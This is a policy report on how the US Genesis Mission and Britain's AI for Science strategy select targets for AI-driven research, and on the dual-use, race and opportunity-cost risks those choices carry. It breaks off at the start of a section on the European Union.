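# How governments choose targets for AI-driven science, and the safety risks of that choice

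## What does it mean for a government to choose a target for AI-driven science?

AI-driven science is research in which AI models generate hypotheses, design or run experiments, or analyse results as a main part of the work. Several governments now fund it, and some also set targets, which are scientific or technical problems they name for their AI research money and facilities to solve. The United States does this through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that began in November 2025, and Britain does it through a strategy from the same month. "Produce drug candidates ready for trials within 100 days" is a target. "Health" is too broad to be one, and a grant to study a single protein is too narrow.

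The choice of targets affects how much dangerous knowledge publicly funded research produces, how much pressure rival states put on one another to compete, and which other research never happens.

### The parts of AI-driven science

AI-driven science needs data, such as genome sequences, weather records and the properties of crystals. Many of the most useful datasets exist because a government decided to build them. *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the US president from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gives the examples of federal weather data and the Materials Project, which maps inorganic crystals.

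A scientific foundation model is a large AI model that learns from data of this kind and that researchers can then adapt to many tasks. The US National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) contrasts such models with older AI systems, each built for a single task. Researchers usually adapt a foundation model by training it a little further on new data, a step called fine-tuning.

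An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes a series of steps towards a goal. It might search the literature, write and run code, order an experiment, read the result and choose the next step. In an autonomous laboratory, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. If each result feeds the choice of the next experiment, researchers call the process a closed loop. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that laboratories of this kind already run around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

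All of these parts need computing power. Kratsios notes that the clusters used to train the most capable models cost billions of dollars, and private companies own most of that capability.

Two results from autumn 2026 show what the parts can do together. On 2 October, Google and Molecule.one, a chemistry company in Warsaw and San Francisco, gave a problem to Google's model Gemini 4 and to Maria, Molecule.one's combination of chemistry models and a robotic laboratory. The task was to find a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common fragments join through a carbon–carbon bond, a structure that matters for making medicines. According to the news report *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут* ("AI planned 384 chemical experiments in 30 minutes"), the system proposed a reaction within three days. By 12 October it had drafted a plan for 384 experiments,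 which took it half an hour, and chemists then checked and corrected the plan. The first runs did not give the expected result, but the work still went from idea to validated process in 31 days, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*.

The other result comes from physics. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a laboratory in which AI agents proposed research questions, rejected some of them and criticised one another's work. They chose to ask how few calibration settings are needed to predict how quantum spins in diamond respond to a certain family of microwave pulses. The agents derived an answer, checked it by computer and designed an experiment to test it. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting. The agents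 therefore classed the result as inconclusive, changed the measurement protocol and left the pass mark unchanged. The revised experiment passed. The agents' refusal to accept a flawed result that fit their theory is a good sign, because Arai worries that other AI research systems draw conclusions the evidence does not support.

Progress is uneven, mostly because results are easier to check in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can often verify a candidate answer immediately, so an AI system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine, although several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed.

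Who frames the problem is less settled than it was. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey from December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect humans to remain central to framing problems, but Arai's agents already do some of it. Those agents work in a laboratory equipped to study spins in diamond, however, so they would not have ended up working on malaria. The people who decide what the laboratory is for still make the larger choice.

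### Four levels of choice

Governments make that larger choice at four levels, and British policy includes examples of most of them. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* directs up to £137 million of public investment, and a planning paper from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) describes the strategy's structure.

- The field. Britain picked five: advanced materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies.
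- The named target. Britain's first is to use AI, by 2030, to create trial-ready drug candidates within 100 days.
- The funded project. A particular team gets money for particular work, for example a university group that wants to predict which compounds damage the liver.
- The data or model. Somebody decides what to measure, what to train and who may use the product. The British example is OpenBind, a consortium that is building a data resource for drug discovery.

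The choice of a target is a good point at which to assess risk. Nobody can say how risky a field like medical research is as a whole, because it covers both hip replacements and the engineering of viruses. Reviewers can judge a single project, but they see it in isolation and only after the target has drawn in money and staff. A target is specific enough for someone to ask what else the work would make possible, and it is chosen early enough that the plan is still easy to change.

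### Ways of deciding what to study

In public research, scientists usually propose their own questions, other specialists score the proposals (peer review), and an agency funds the ones with the best scores. Missions, challenge prizes and priority-setting exercises each move some of the choice of what to study away from these scientists and reviewers. Suppose a country needs new antibiotics for resistant infections. Under peer review, a microbiologist with an idea about bacterial cell walls competes against colleagues with different ideas, and nobody has to work on resistance.

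A mission is a publicly directed programme that organises research around a stated goal, often with a deadline. For example, a government might promise two new classes of antibiotic in trials by 2035 and then direct grants, hospital purchasing and drug regulation towards meeting that date. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts something as a mission only if it combines a national strategy, a council of ministries and a large research programme, with decisions and information flowing between them. In practice, governments use the word loosely. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* reports 241 active missions in 2025 and criticises "mission-washing", in which officials attach the label to ordinary programmes.

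A challenge prize is a reward announced in advance for the first or best solution to a defined problem. The government would publish a test that a new antibiotic must pass and pay the team whose antibiotic passes. Failed attempts cost the taxpayer nothing. Kratsios thinks prizes work best when the goal is clear but the route is uncertain, and concedes that they are poorly suited to open-ended, curiosity-driven research.

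In a priority-setting exercise, experts or the public rank research options against stated criteria. For example, doctors, patients and microbiologists might score thirty possible lines of work on antibiotics for likely benefit, cost and fairness. The exercise does not include funding for the research, and a funder may follow or ignore the ranking.

The methods are easy to combine. Mathis and Smith (2025), in *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs*, want NASA to offer prize-like rewards for reaching clear "finish lines" in research on the origin of life, a field that they think suffers from vague questions. They want their colleagues to agree on the questions rather than have the agency impose them, as astronomers and physicists have to agree when they plan a space mission or a giant instrument.

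Peer review also has weaknesses. Kratsios, who is arguing for reform, credits it with separating good science from bad but argues that it struggles to tell the exceptional from the merely good. Reviewers of the same proposal at the US National Institutes of Health often contradict one another, and their disagreement does more damage when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten. Such disagreement would be just as much of a problem for a panel that picks targets.

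### Why the target matters more when AI does the work

A conventional study of yeast produces papers about yeast, while an AI-driven study may also produce a dataset, a model and an automated laboratory that later users can apply to other targets.

This has already happened with Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that Ross King developed for drug discovery. King's group has since added language models and automated reasoning and used the robot to study the biology of brewer's yeast, where the system identified questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the outcomes (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). Molecule.one's laboratory changed projects faster. Before the work with Gemini 4, the company had paired the same laboratory with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on an unrelated reaction, and the AI systems picked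 that project's research area themselves.

Some governments plan for reuse from the start. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes the American priorities as "stress tests" for one shared platform of data, models, agents and experiments. Some of the American targets are themselves general tools, such as autonomous laboratories and the prediction of living systems. Even approving a target with a plain medical purpose, tracing the environmental origins of disease, means approving the tools and data the department proposes for it: linked genetic, exposure and health data, models that infer causes from them, and autonomous laboratories for screening.

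One can overstate this, because a particle accelerator also serves many experiments, and Eve needed new software before it could work on a different subject. The National Academies' committee found that foundation models, which first succeeded with language and images, are hard to adapt to simulations that must obey physical laws, and that engineers lack settled methods for checking such models. Reusing a model therefore takes work, but unlike an accelerator, it can be copied for almost nothing by anyone with access to the file. A government that later regrets a target may not be able to take back the models built for it.

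The official advice on picking problems for AI gives little weight to what else people could do with the solutions. Kratsios's criteria for today's systems concern only whether AI can solve the problem. He recommends problems with a vast space of possible answers, plenty of structured data and a clear measure of progress. The model case is protein structure prediction, which had decades of laboratory data and a regular public contest to score the methods.

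### Three kinds of risk

Dual-use exposure is the extent to which work on a target produces knowledge, data, models or equipment that someone could use to cause serious harm. For example, a model that ranks candidate drugs by toxicity helps chemists discard the poisonous ones, but the same ranking gives an attacker a list of poisons. A model that forecasts rainfall is far less useful to an attacker.

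Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and accept more risk because each fears that the other will win. Suppose two pizza shops on the same street compete by advertising faster delivery. Neither owner wants riders to run red lights, but each expects to lose customers by slowing down first. States can end up in the same position over a technology, and a government that publicly names a target shows its rivals what to race towards.

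Opportunity cost is the value of the best research given up when money, people and computing go to a chosen target. Even a worthwhile target has an opportunity cost. In AI-driven science, the research given up can include whole methods as well as subjects. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, warned in 2024 that funders might start to favour work simply because it uses a lot of AI, and so close off areas of research that do not use it.

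### Should governments direct research at all?

The oldest argument for public direction is that markets neglect some problems. Companies fund research they can profit from, and they cannot easily charge for a theorem or for a drug whose patients are poor. Automation could strengthen this bias. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) considers a market in which AI systems trade hypotheses and the expected financial return on each hypothesis would determine its priority. It proposes heavily subsidised public computing as one correction. By Kratsios's figures, American companies already spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times what government and higher education spend together. Industry is also filling gaps in academic computing as public science budgets shrink, according to *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), so suppliers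 of computing may choose some research targets if governments do not.

Another argument for choosing a target is that it helps coordinate research. No single laboratory will build a dataset that many laboratories need, and ministries that plan separately send firms conflicting signals. The benefits the OECD hopes missions will bring include stable signals, enough money in one place to make a difference, and support for several rival solutions until it is clear which one works. The OECD calls this a "wish list" and accepts that missions have not yet had time to prove their effectiveness.

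Choosing a target also raises the question of democratic accountability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats priority-setting as unavoidably ethical, because scarce resources go to some groups' problems and not to others'. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that even if an AI understood human values perfectly and chose correctly, its choice would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. This argument supports public deliberation more than it supports governments, since a minister who picks targets in private bypasses the community just as much.

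Nobody can foresee where discoveries will come from, which is an argument against choosing targets. Riemann's abstract geometry later made general relativity possible, and group theory led to modern cryptographic codes. No sensible list of national targets would have included either for those uses. Kratsios gives both examples in a report that urges government to set clear scientific goals, and accepts that in some areas "the fog is too thick" for anything except open exploration. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes basic research as slow progress broken by "serendipitous revolutions", yet it also asks funding agencies to guide the field through their calls for proposals. An agency with a finite budget has to favour some questions, so the argument is strongest against narrow targets and against putting most of the money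 into them.

The other objection is that politicians choose targets for political reasons. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes this objection to the Genesis Mission, arguing that its priorities come from national security and industrial competitiveness rather than from the scientific community. An elected government that puts security first may still satisfy the accountability argument, if the public had a real say. The objection is stronger when priorities change faster than research can produce results. Most current missions are at most five or six years old, yet the OECD reports that by 2024 many of the governments that had set them up to tackle problems such as climate change were already turning towards competitiveness and defence.

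## How did the United States choose the targets of its Genesis Mission?

The Department of Energy drew up the first list of American targets, and the White House then worked with other agencies to extend it. Officials stated two main tests: the problem had to matter to the country, and AI had to be able to speed up work on it. They stated no test for whether a solution could also cause serious harm. Most of the safeguards in the documents protect the mission's data and computers or make its AI systems more reliable.

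### The procedure

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order's name for the targets is "national science and technology challenges", and it tells officials how to choose them:

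1. Within 60 days, the secretary of energy sends the White House a detailed list of at least 20 challenges.
2. Within another 30 days, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reviews the list and works with other agencies to expand it. Agencies can propose challenges of their own through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across the federal government.
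3. The agencies work on the challenges using a shared platform of computers, data, AI models and automated laboratories, which the Department of Energy runs.
4. Every year, the secretary reviews and updates the list in consultation with the science adviser and the council.

The order sets few conditions for the list. Each challenge must be "of national importance", and the secretary must think the mission could help solve it. Together, the challenges must span the administration's priority domains, which include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. The secretary has discretion over the rest. A plan to design better vaccines and a plan to predict which mutations help a virus spread could both count as biotechnology, and nothing in the order would lead an official to treat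 them differently.

The yearly update to the targets has to reflect progress, "emerging national needs" and the administration's research priorities. An official could probably cite national needs to drop a dangerous target, but nobody is required to check whether the targets are dangerous.

Congress, outside scientists and the public have no formal part in choosing the targets, though Congress can refuse to fund the work. The list therefore gets its democratic authority from an elected president rather than from public debate about which problems matter most.

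### The February list

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. According to its *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, officials selected each one for its potential to bring Americans measurable benefits and to speed up progress through the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships with companies.

*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, looks for problems with "good data scaling laws". A problem has these if an AI model for it keeps improving as developers enlarge the model and train it on more data. For example, if a model predicts how hot gas behaves in a fusion reactor, and its errors shrink by about a fifth every time the training data doubles, the department can roughly estimate how much the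 next doubling would reduce them. Gil wants teams working on such problems to get far more computing power, data and expertise. Some other problems may have to wait because they lack suitable data or need better AI methods than anyone has.

Gil's test favours problems for which the department already holds the data. For example, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Gil was speaking, had built a model of nuclear and particle physics with 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's own collider.

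The list itself, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, shows the same preference. Every entry has four headings: challenge, AI solution, justification and national impact. Under "justification", officials mostly describe the data, equipment and staff that the department would bring. For the clean-up of radioactive waste, for example, they cite more than 30 years of operating data from the department's own processing plants. This is a good reason to give the department the work, but a weaker reason to choose nuclear waste over another problem.

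Eight of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security, which the department handles through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The others include fusion power, the electric grid, particle accelerators, critical minerals, and oil and gas.

Some entries are much closer to measurable targets than others. The nuclear energy entry aims to get reactors built at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half. The fundamental physics entry proposes an AI model that learns from particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the universe at once, but gives no number or date for judging whether it has succeeded.

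Even the numerical targets are not always consistent. In the list, the target for the electric grid challenge is to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by "at least 10%", but in the press release it is "up to 10 percent". A 3% improvement would meet only the press release's target.

### The July list

Kratsios announced a wider set of challenges at a summit on 22 July 2026. More than 15 agencies helped to write the full list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which has 33 challenges in five groups:

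- Health (4): the causes of chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and the health of veterans.
- Industry (5): manufacturing, industrial biology, critical minerals, microelectronics and data centres.
- Infrastructure and energy (7): buildings and transport, nuclear power, fusion, nuclear clean-up, water, the grid and underground energy.
- Discovery (8): two challenges on quantum technology, plus autonomous laboratories, living systems, materials, particle accelerators, fundamental physics and old data from space missions.
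- Threats (9): biological threats, weapon design, five challenges on nuclear security, software and space.

Ten of the 33 challenges are new, including all four on health. One broad challenge on nuclear deterrence replaces four from February, which dealt with old nuclear records, experiments, weapons production and safety paperwork. The other 22 carry over, some in a wider form. For instance, a challenge about buildings now also covers roads, bridges and ports.

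The preface gives the only stated test for the whole list. Officials looked for "consequential problems" where AI can change how fast scientists work and which questions they can answer. They did not explain how they compared problems or say which proposals they rejected.

The list's exact contents are also a little unclear. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes a challenge called "Stewarding America's Natural Resources", in which the Department of the Interior would combine its data on minerals, water, underground energy and living things. The full list has no such entry, although it has separate ones on minerals, water and underground energy.

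The July list is better balanced in one respect, because it adds a protective target for biology, meaning one whose main product reduces a danger. The agencies want to detect unfamiliar pathogens early, improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and trace an outbreak to its source. The February list included one biotechnology challenge, but its protective targets covered nuclear threats, such as secret weapons programmes, and not biological ones. Officials have not said whether they added the new target to fill that gap.

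### Safeguards in the order

The order's safeguards concern access to the mission's data, models and computers. The department must meet federal standards for cybersecurity, classified information and supply-chain security. Outside collaborators must obey privacy and export-control rules, and the department must vet everyone who wants to use the platform.

These rules could prevent harm by stopping a terrorist from logging in and using the platform's models to design a toxin. However, they do not address an approved user who turns out to be malicious, or an honest team that publishes a dangerous result. They also do not affect the choice of targets, because they govern how people use the platform, not its purpose.

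The order comes closest to addressing laboratory safety where it instructs officials to review the government's robotic laboratories and the "technical and operational standards" they need. Officials could include safety in those standards, but the order does not require it.

The secretary must also report to the president every year on:

- the state of the platform
- progress in connecting the national laboratories and other research partners to it
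- the number and training of users
- research results, including publications and prototypes
- partnerships with companies, including any products that reach the market
- any further powers or support that the mission needs.

These headings omit accidents, attempted misuse and results too dangerous to publish, so an official who followed them closely would record a paper containing a recipe for a nerve agent as an ordinary publication.

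The first report was due on 24 November 2026, and the order does not require anyone to make it public. That day, the Department of Energy issued a short public summary, *FACT SHEET* (2026), which is mostly a tally of projects, partners and computers.

### Safeguards in the lists

Neither list has a heading for risk. In the February list, safeguards appear almost only in the nuclear security entries. One of these proposes an AI system that would combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports to advise teams during nuclear emergencies. Officials wanted "rigorous red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and "auditable human-approval workflows", in which a person signs off on decisions and leaves a record.

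Several other nuclear entries have similar wording:

- The system that watches for secret weapons programmes would undergo continuous testing and red-teaming.
- AI that runs experiments at nuclear facilities would have approval gates and logs.
- AI that helps to design and produce weapons would have human supervision and controls that auditors can check.
- AI that writes safety documents for hazardous sites would have its output tested.

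Outside nuclear security, the entries contain only scattered phrases about safety, such as a promise to keep a "human in the loop" in designing and operating reactors. The entries on biotechnology and autonomous laboratories contain none.

Most of these measures guard against an AI system that gives bad advice. Officials wanted red-teaming and human approval in nuclear emergencies so that teams could use the system "without sacrificing reliability". These precautions are sensible, but even a perfectly reliable system can produce knowledge that helps an attacker.

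Human review can also come late. In the challenge on materials for nuclear weapons, AI agents would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium before passing only the best options to scientists.

The July list dropped some of the safety wording. The nuclear emergency entry no longer mentions red-teaming or human approval, although it now proposes partly autonomous drones and robots that would take samples in contested areas. The entry on secret weapons programmes no longer mentions red-teaming either, and the term does not appear anywhere else in the list. Other protections were kept or added. Weapons experts stay responsible for the most serious technical judgements, engineers can monitor and steer the AI that designs weapon components, and the health challenges include a promise to protect patients' privacy.

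The change may be only editorial, and the teams may still plan to do all the testing. Officials may also have discussed possible misuse in private, since the national laboratories have decades of experience with dangerous materials and secrets. Separate federal rules on dangerous biological research apply to individual projects, whatever the target. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials ever rejected or changed a challenge because it was dangerous. This gap is serious for a target like predicting living systems, because the resulting tools could help attackers as well as doctors.

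### From challenges to projects

A challenge has little effect until somebody funds work on it. On 17 March 2026, six Department of Energy offices invited applications for funding in *The Genesis Mission* (2026). The call had 21 topics and roughly 99 narrower focus areas, according to Mississippi State University's guide for applicants, *Genesis Mission*. The 21 topics only partly match the 26 challenges, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out. So staff in the department's programme offices made a second, finer choice of targets when they wrote the focus areas.

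Small teams could apply for Phase I awards. Phase II was for large teams, which could get $6 million to $15 million over three years and had to include partners from a national laboratory, a company, and a university or other nonprofit.

There is little evidence on how reviewers judged the applications. MIT (2026) hosts an AI-generated summary of a webinar for applicants, which lists four criteria: scientific innovation, the potential advantage of using AI, relevance to the department's work, and the strength of the team and its plan. Every award also goes through a review of research, technology and economic security. If the summary is accurate, possible harm was not one of the merit criteria. The security review might identify a partner with ties to a hostile government, but I would not expect it to identify a dangerous idea from a trusted team.

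The call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and the Department of Energy has since picked 297 projects, or about one for every 17 submissions. It chose 278 of them in July, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and other nonprofits 4. The department added 12 large projects and 6 small ones in October, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the department's new term for AI. These figures add up to 296, one short of 297, and the department has not explained the difference.

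The projects are much more concrete than the challenges. One team will try to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid within 24 hours. Another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models that help engineer crops and microbes. These descriptions are specific enough that a reviewer could ask sensible questions about misuse, such as who will be able to download the RNA models.

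### How much money is there?

Published totals for the mission range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $5 billion because they include different things. The figures for Congress in this table come from Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | Awards for building the shared platform | IFP |
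| $293 million | The March 2026 call for projects | Department of Energy |
| $159 million | The 12 large projects of October 2026 | Department of Energy |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | White House |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, access to AI models and other help from companies | Wilkinson |
| $1.2 billion | The president's request for a new AI and quantum office, which both chambers of Congress rejected | Wilkinson |
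| $467.8 million | The ceiling for 2027 in a Senate draft | Wilkinson |

The most confusing figure is the $5 billion, which the White House describes as commitments from many agencies, in the form of awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. Skinner (2026) instead reported that the 278 projects of July would share up to that amount. The White House's description fits the other figures much better, because $5 billion split among 278 projects averages about $18 million each, more than the advertised maximum for a large team.

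Much of the $5 billion can be traced to three agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts its contribution at more than $1.2 billion. The Department of War (formerly Defence) expects to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years, by Skinner's figures. The National Science Foundation announced $583 million, mostly for 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely. Together, these sums make up about $3.3 billion of the total, if the White House included all of them.

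Some of this money is not new. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the agency's share as current and planned funding "aligned" to the challenges, so it may include research that NIH would have paid for anyway. The OECD's complaint about "mission-washing" could apply to part of the total. In the NIH statement, the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, promises responsible governance and data security "from the outset", mainly in response to worries about patient data.

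The cost of the 297 projects is also uncertain. The largest, a three-year nuclear energy project, gets $60 million. Together with the 12 large projects announced in October, it accounts for $219 million of the $293 million in the call. The other 284 projects would have to share the remaining $74 million, or about $260,000 each. Either most of the awards are small, or the department has committed more than it advertised. The July announcement did not include a total. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) separately lists $96 million for early-career researchers, which the department announced on the same day as the October awards.

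Most of the department's money for the mission comes from its regular research budget, according to IFP. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear security agency. Temporary funding at last year's level runs out on 11 December, and Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding". Congress had no formal say over the list of targets, but its budget decision will affect how many of them get serious work.

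### Are there too many targets?

IFP supports the mission but thinks it has too many goals, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one. It made this argument shortly before the July announcements, when there were still 26 challenges.

IFP's argument is partly about money. It cites the Janelia Research Campus, a private institute with a budget of about $100 million a year, which plans to work solely on using AI to understand the brain of one small transparent fish. The department's call offered an average of about $14 million for each of its 21 topics, or $3 million for each focus area. The comparison is not quite fair, because the national laboratories already have supercomputers, instruments and staff that the call did not have to pay for, but $3 million is still very little for a problem that is supposed to be of national importance.

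IFP also finds that the challenges come largely from existing projects at the 17 national laboratories. The nuclear energy challenge builds on computer models of reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, and the grid challenge builds on simulations at a laboratory in Colorado. Starting from existing work may bring results sooner, because the teams, data and equipment are in place. But this pattern suggests that officials asked what the laboratories could do with AI more often than which problems most needed solving. The July list weakens this criticism a little, because many of the new challenges came from other agencies, and universities lead most of the funded projects.

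The shortage of measurable outcomes is harder to defend. IFP wants the department to state, for example, how much it expects to lower electricity prices or nuclear clean-up costs. Congress could then judge whether the money was well spent. Clear outcomes would also help with safety, because reviewers can examine the likely products of a specific goal much more easily than those of a broad one such as improving biology.

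IFP also argues that the department has not decided whether its main aim is to solve the challenges or to build a platform for all scientists. Nuclear clean-up, for example, mostly needs the records and experts of a few sites, while a general platform has to connect data, computers and robotic laboratories across the department. Trying to do both at once could leave neither with enough staff or money.

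IFP would shorten the list by keeping the areas where government adds something that companies cannot, such as basic science, classified research and coordinating the national grid. It would be more cautious about AI models and autonomous laboratories, where companies are investing heavily. These criteria do not include danger. A challenge on nuclear weapons would do well under them, because only the government can do the work.

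IFP also accepts that cutting the list would be politically difficult. Each laboratory specialises in different problems, so a shorter list could leave some out, and members of Congress may not vote for a mission that excludes the laboratory in their state. IFP proposes to protect existing grants and let every laboratory compete for the challenges that remain.

The government publicly justifies its broad range of targets by the need for cooperation. In the preface to the July list, officials describe problems too large for any single laboratory, university, company or agency. Research on chronic disease, for example, could combine the health department's long-term patient records, the Environmental Protection Agency's data on chemicals, and the Department of Energy's supercomputers. The White House adds that the data and computing power already exist across the government, so a shared platform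 lets many agencies use them without each building its own.

There is also a technical reason to choose varied challenges. The department treats them as "stress tests" for the platform, and a varied set would show early on if a platform that works for fusion could fail on genomes or satellite images.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they make a stronger case for a platform with many users than for 33 national targets. Agencies can share data and computers without declaring every use a national priority. And a stress test needs a clear criterion for passing, which many of the challenges do not have.

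The government has so far done the opposite of what IFP advised, adding more challenges and more agencies, with 20 agencies involved by November. A long list also makes safety harder to build in, because somebody would have to examine dozens of challenges and about a hundred focus areas. The next chance to change course is a second competition in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The Department of Energy plans to update the topics and focus areas for that competition, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026).

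## How do Britain, the European Union, China and Japan choose their targets?

Britain has published one AI for Science mission, compared with 33 American challenges. The European Union mostly picks fields and lets researchers propose the problems. China directs AI towards whole branches of science and technology, while Japan has a long-term goal of automating discovery. Officials in all four choose targets mainly by national strength, economic or social need, and the chance of progress with AI. They deal with safety mostly through separate rules and programmes.

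### Britain's priority areas

The UK government picked its five areas because Britain is already strong in them, AI could speed them up, and they fit the government's wider plans, especially the industrial strategy, which backs eight sectors of the economy. Within each area, officials prioritise work that will soon have effects citizens can feel.

These criteria help a medium-sized country avoid spreading its money too thinly, but they can exclude valuable work. Ministers introduced the strategy with examples of what AI could do for the public, including better flood forecasts, yet environmental science is not one of the five areas. However, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, says in its strategic framework for AI that it plans to invest both in the five areas and in "high potential areas" elsewhere, including environmental science.

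The areas are only fields, so the missions are the actual targets. Officials define a mission as a specific, ambitious target that has a deadline and can be reached only through a breakthrough using AI. They hope missions will concentrate resources, attract private investment and make many other discoveries possible.

### The 100-day drug mission

Britain's first mission covers the work that comes before a drug is tested in people. Officials expect AI to help at several points:

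- AI agents would search the literature and health data for proteins or genes that a drug could act on.
- Models would predict how tightly a candidate drug binds to a protein. The OpenBind consortium has £8 million to collect the data for this.
- Other models would predict how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and whether it is toxic. A related £30 million research hub will develop alternatives to animal tests.
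- Regulators would learn to judge evidence from such models, so that slow approval does not cancel out the time saved.

The mission is more specific than most of the American challenges, but officials have not said when the 100 days begin. A team that starts with a well-understood protein has a much easier task than one that starts with an unknown disease. Officials also have not said how many drugs must meet the deadline, so one lucky candidate might be enough.

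The mission is partly meant to protect people from new diseases. Officials want to be able to use the same methods during a pandemic, and they link the mission to the international "100 Days Mission" for responding quickly to such diseases.

### The further missions

In the strategy, the government promised to launch "a handful" of further missions in 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and UKRI were to choose them, with help from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and studies future technologies. They were also to consult universities, companies, learned academies and research funders. This gives outside experts a clearer role than they had in the American process. The public has no stated role, and officials did not publish a scoring system or a list of candidate missions.

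The department no longer exists. Its responsibilities were split in 2026 between a new business and science department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The reorganisation may have delayed the choice. In April, the science minister told Parliament about the strategy's work on computing, data, training and autonomous laboratories, but did not mention a new mission (Vallance, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). UKRI's framework and its published AI plans for 2026–27 do not include one either.

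Meanwhile, other parts of government have continued to choose problems. In March 2026, the UK government announced Sunrise, a £45 million supercomputer for fusion research. The energy department is paying for it and, without needing a mission, has already named three specific problems within fusion that it should help solve: turbulence in the hot gas inside a reactor, materials that can survive there, and ways to breed tritium fuel.

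Individual researchers still make many of the smaller choices. In September, UKRI opened a £5 million competition for one-year projects that apply AI to problems in priority disciplines. Each project can cost up to £250,000, so the competition will probably fund a few dozen at most.

### How much money follows the British targets?

The strategy's £137 million comes from a wider £2 billion AI budget for 2026 to 2030. Spread evenly over four years, the £137 million would be about £34 million a year, less than half a percent of UKRI's £9.2 billion budget for 2026–27. UKRI plans to spend £3.7 billion of that £9.2 billion on curiosity-driven research.

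Being a priority can also bring computing time. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science* offered projects between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours on public supercomputers. (A GPU hour is one hour's work by one of the chips used to train AI.) The call was open to the five areas and to research on automating discovery. For missions, officials planned to let a project use about 80% of the system for two weeks.

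### Where does misuse come in?

In their foreword to the strategy, ministers warn of a "profound risk" that Britain will move too slowly and fall behind other countries. Elsewhere, officials discuss AI errors, research integrity, privacy, cybersecurity and environmental damage. They come closest to discussing misuse in a plan for AI systems that carry out research from start to finish. Under this plan, officials would work with the developers on a framework for safe deployment and consider issues specific to each field, "such as biological security implications".

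That framework could be useful, but it concerns how scientists use AI tools and does not affect which missions officials choose. The plan for selecting further missions has no safety criterion. UKRI's framework addresses misuse a little more directly. Charlotte Deane, who leads UKRI's AI programme, lists malicious use among the issues it must take into account, and UKRI may require some projects to use tools and training for responsible AI. These measures also apply after someone has chosen the target.

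Britain has announced more funding for a separate protective programme than the maximum for AI for Science. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million in October for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, and £65 million is for stronger surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

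This target is meant to improve safety, and it shows that the government takes biological risk seriously. But the other targets still need a safety check. Better detection might limit the damage from an engineered virus, but it would not help officials decide whether a drug-discovery project should publish its toxicity model.

### The European Union

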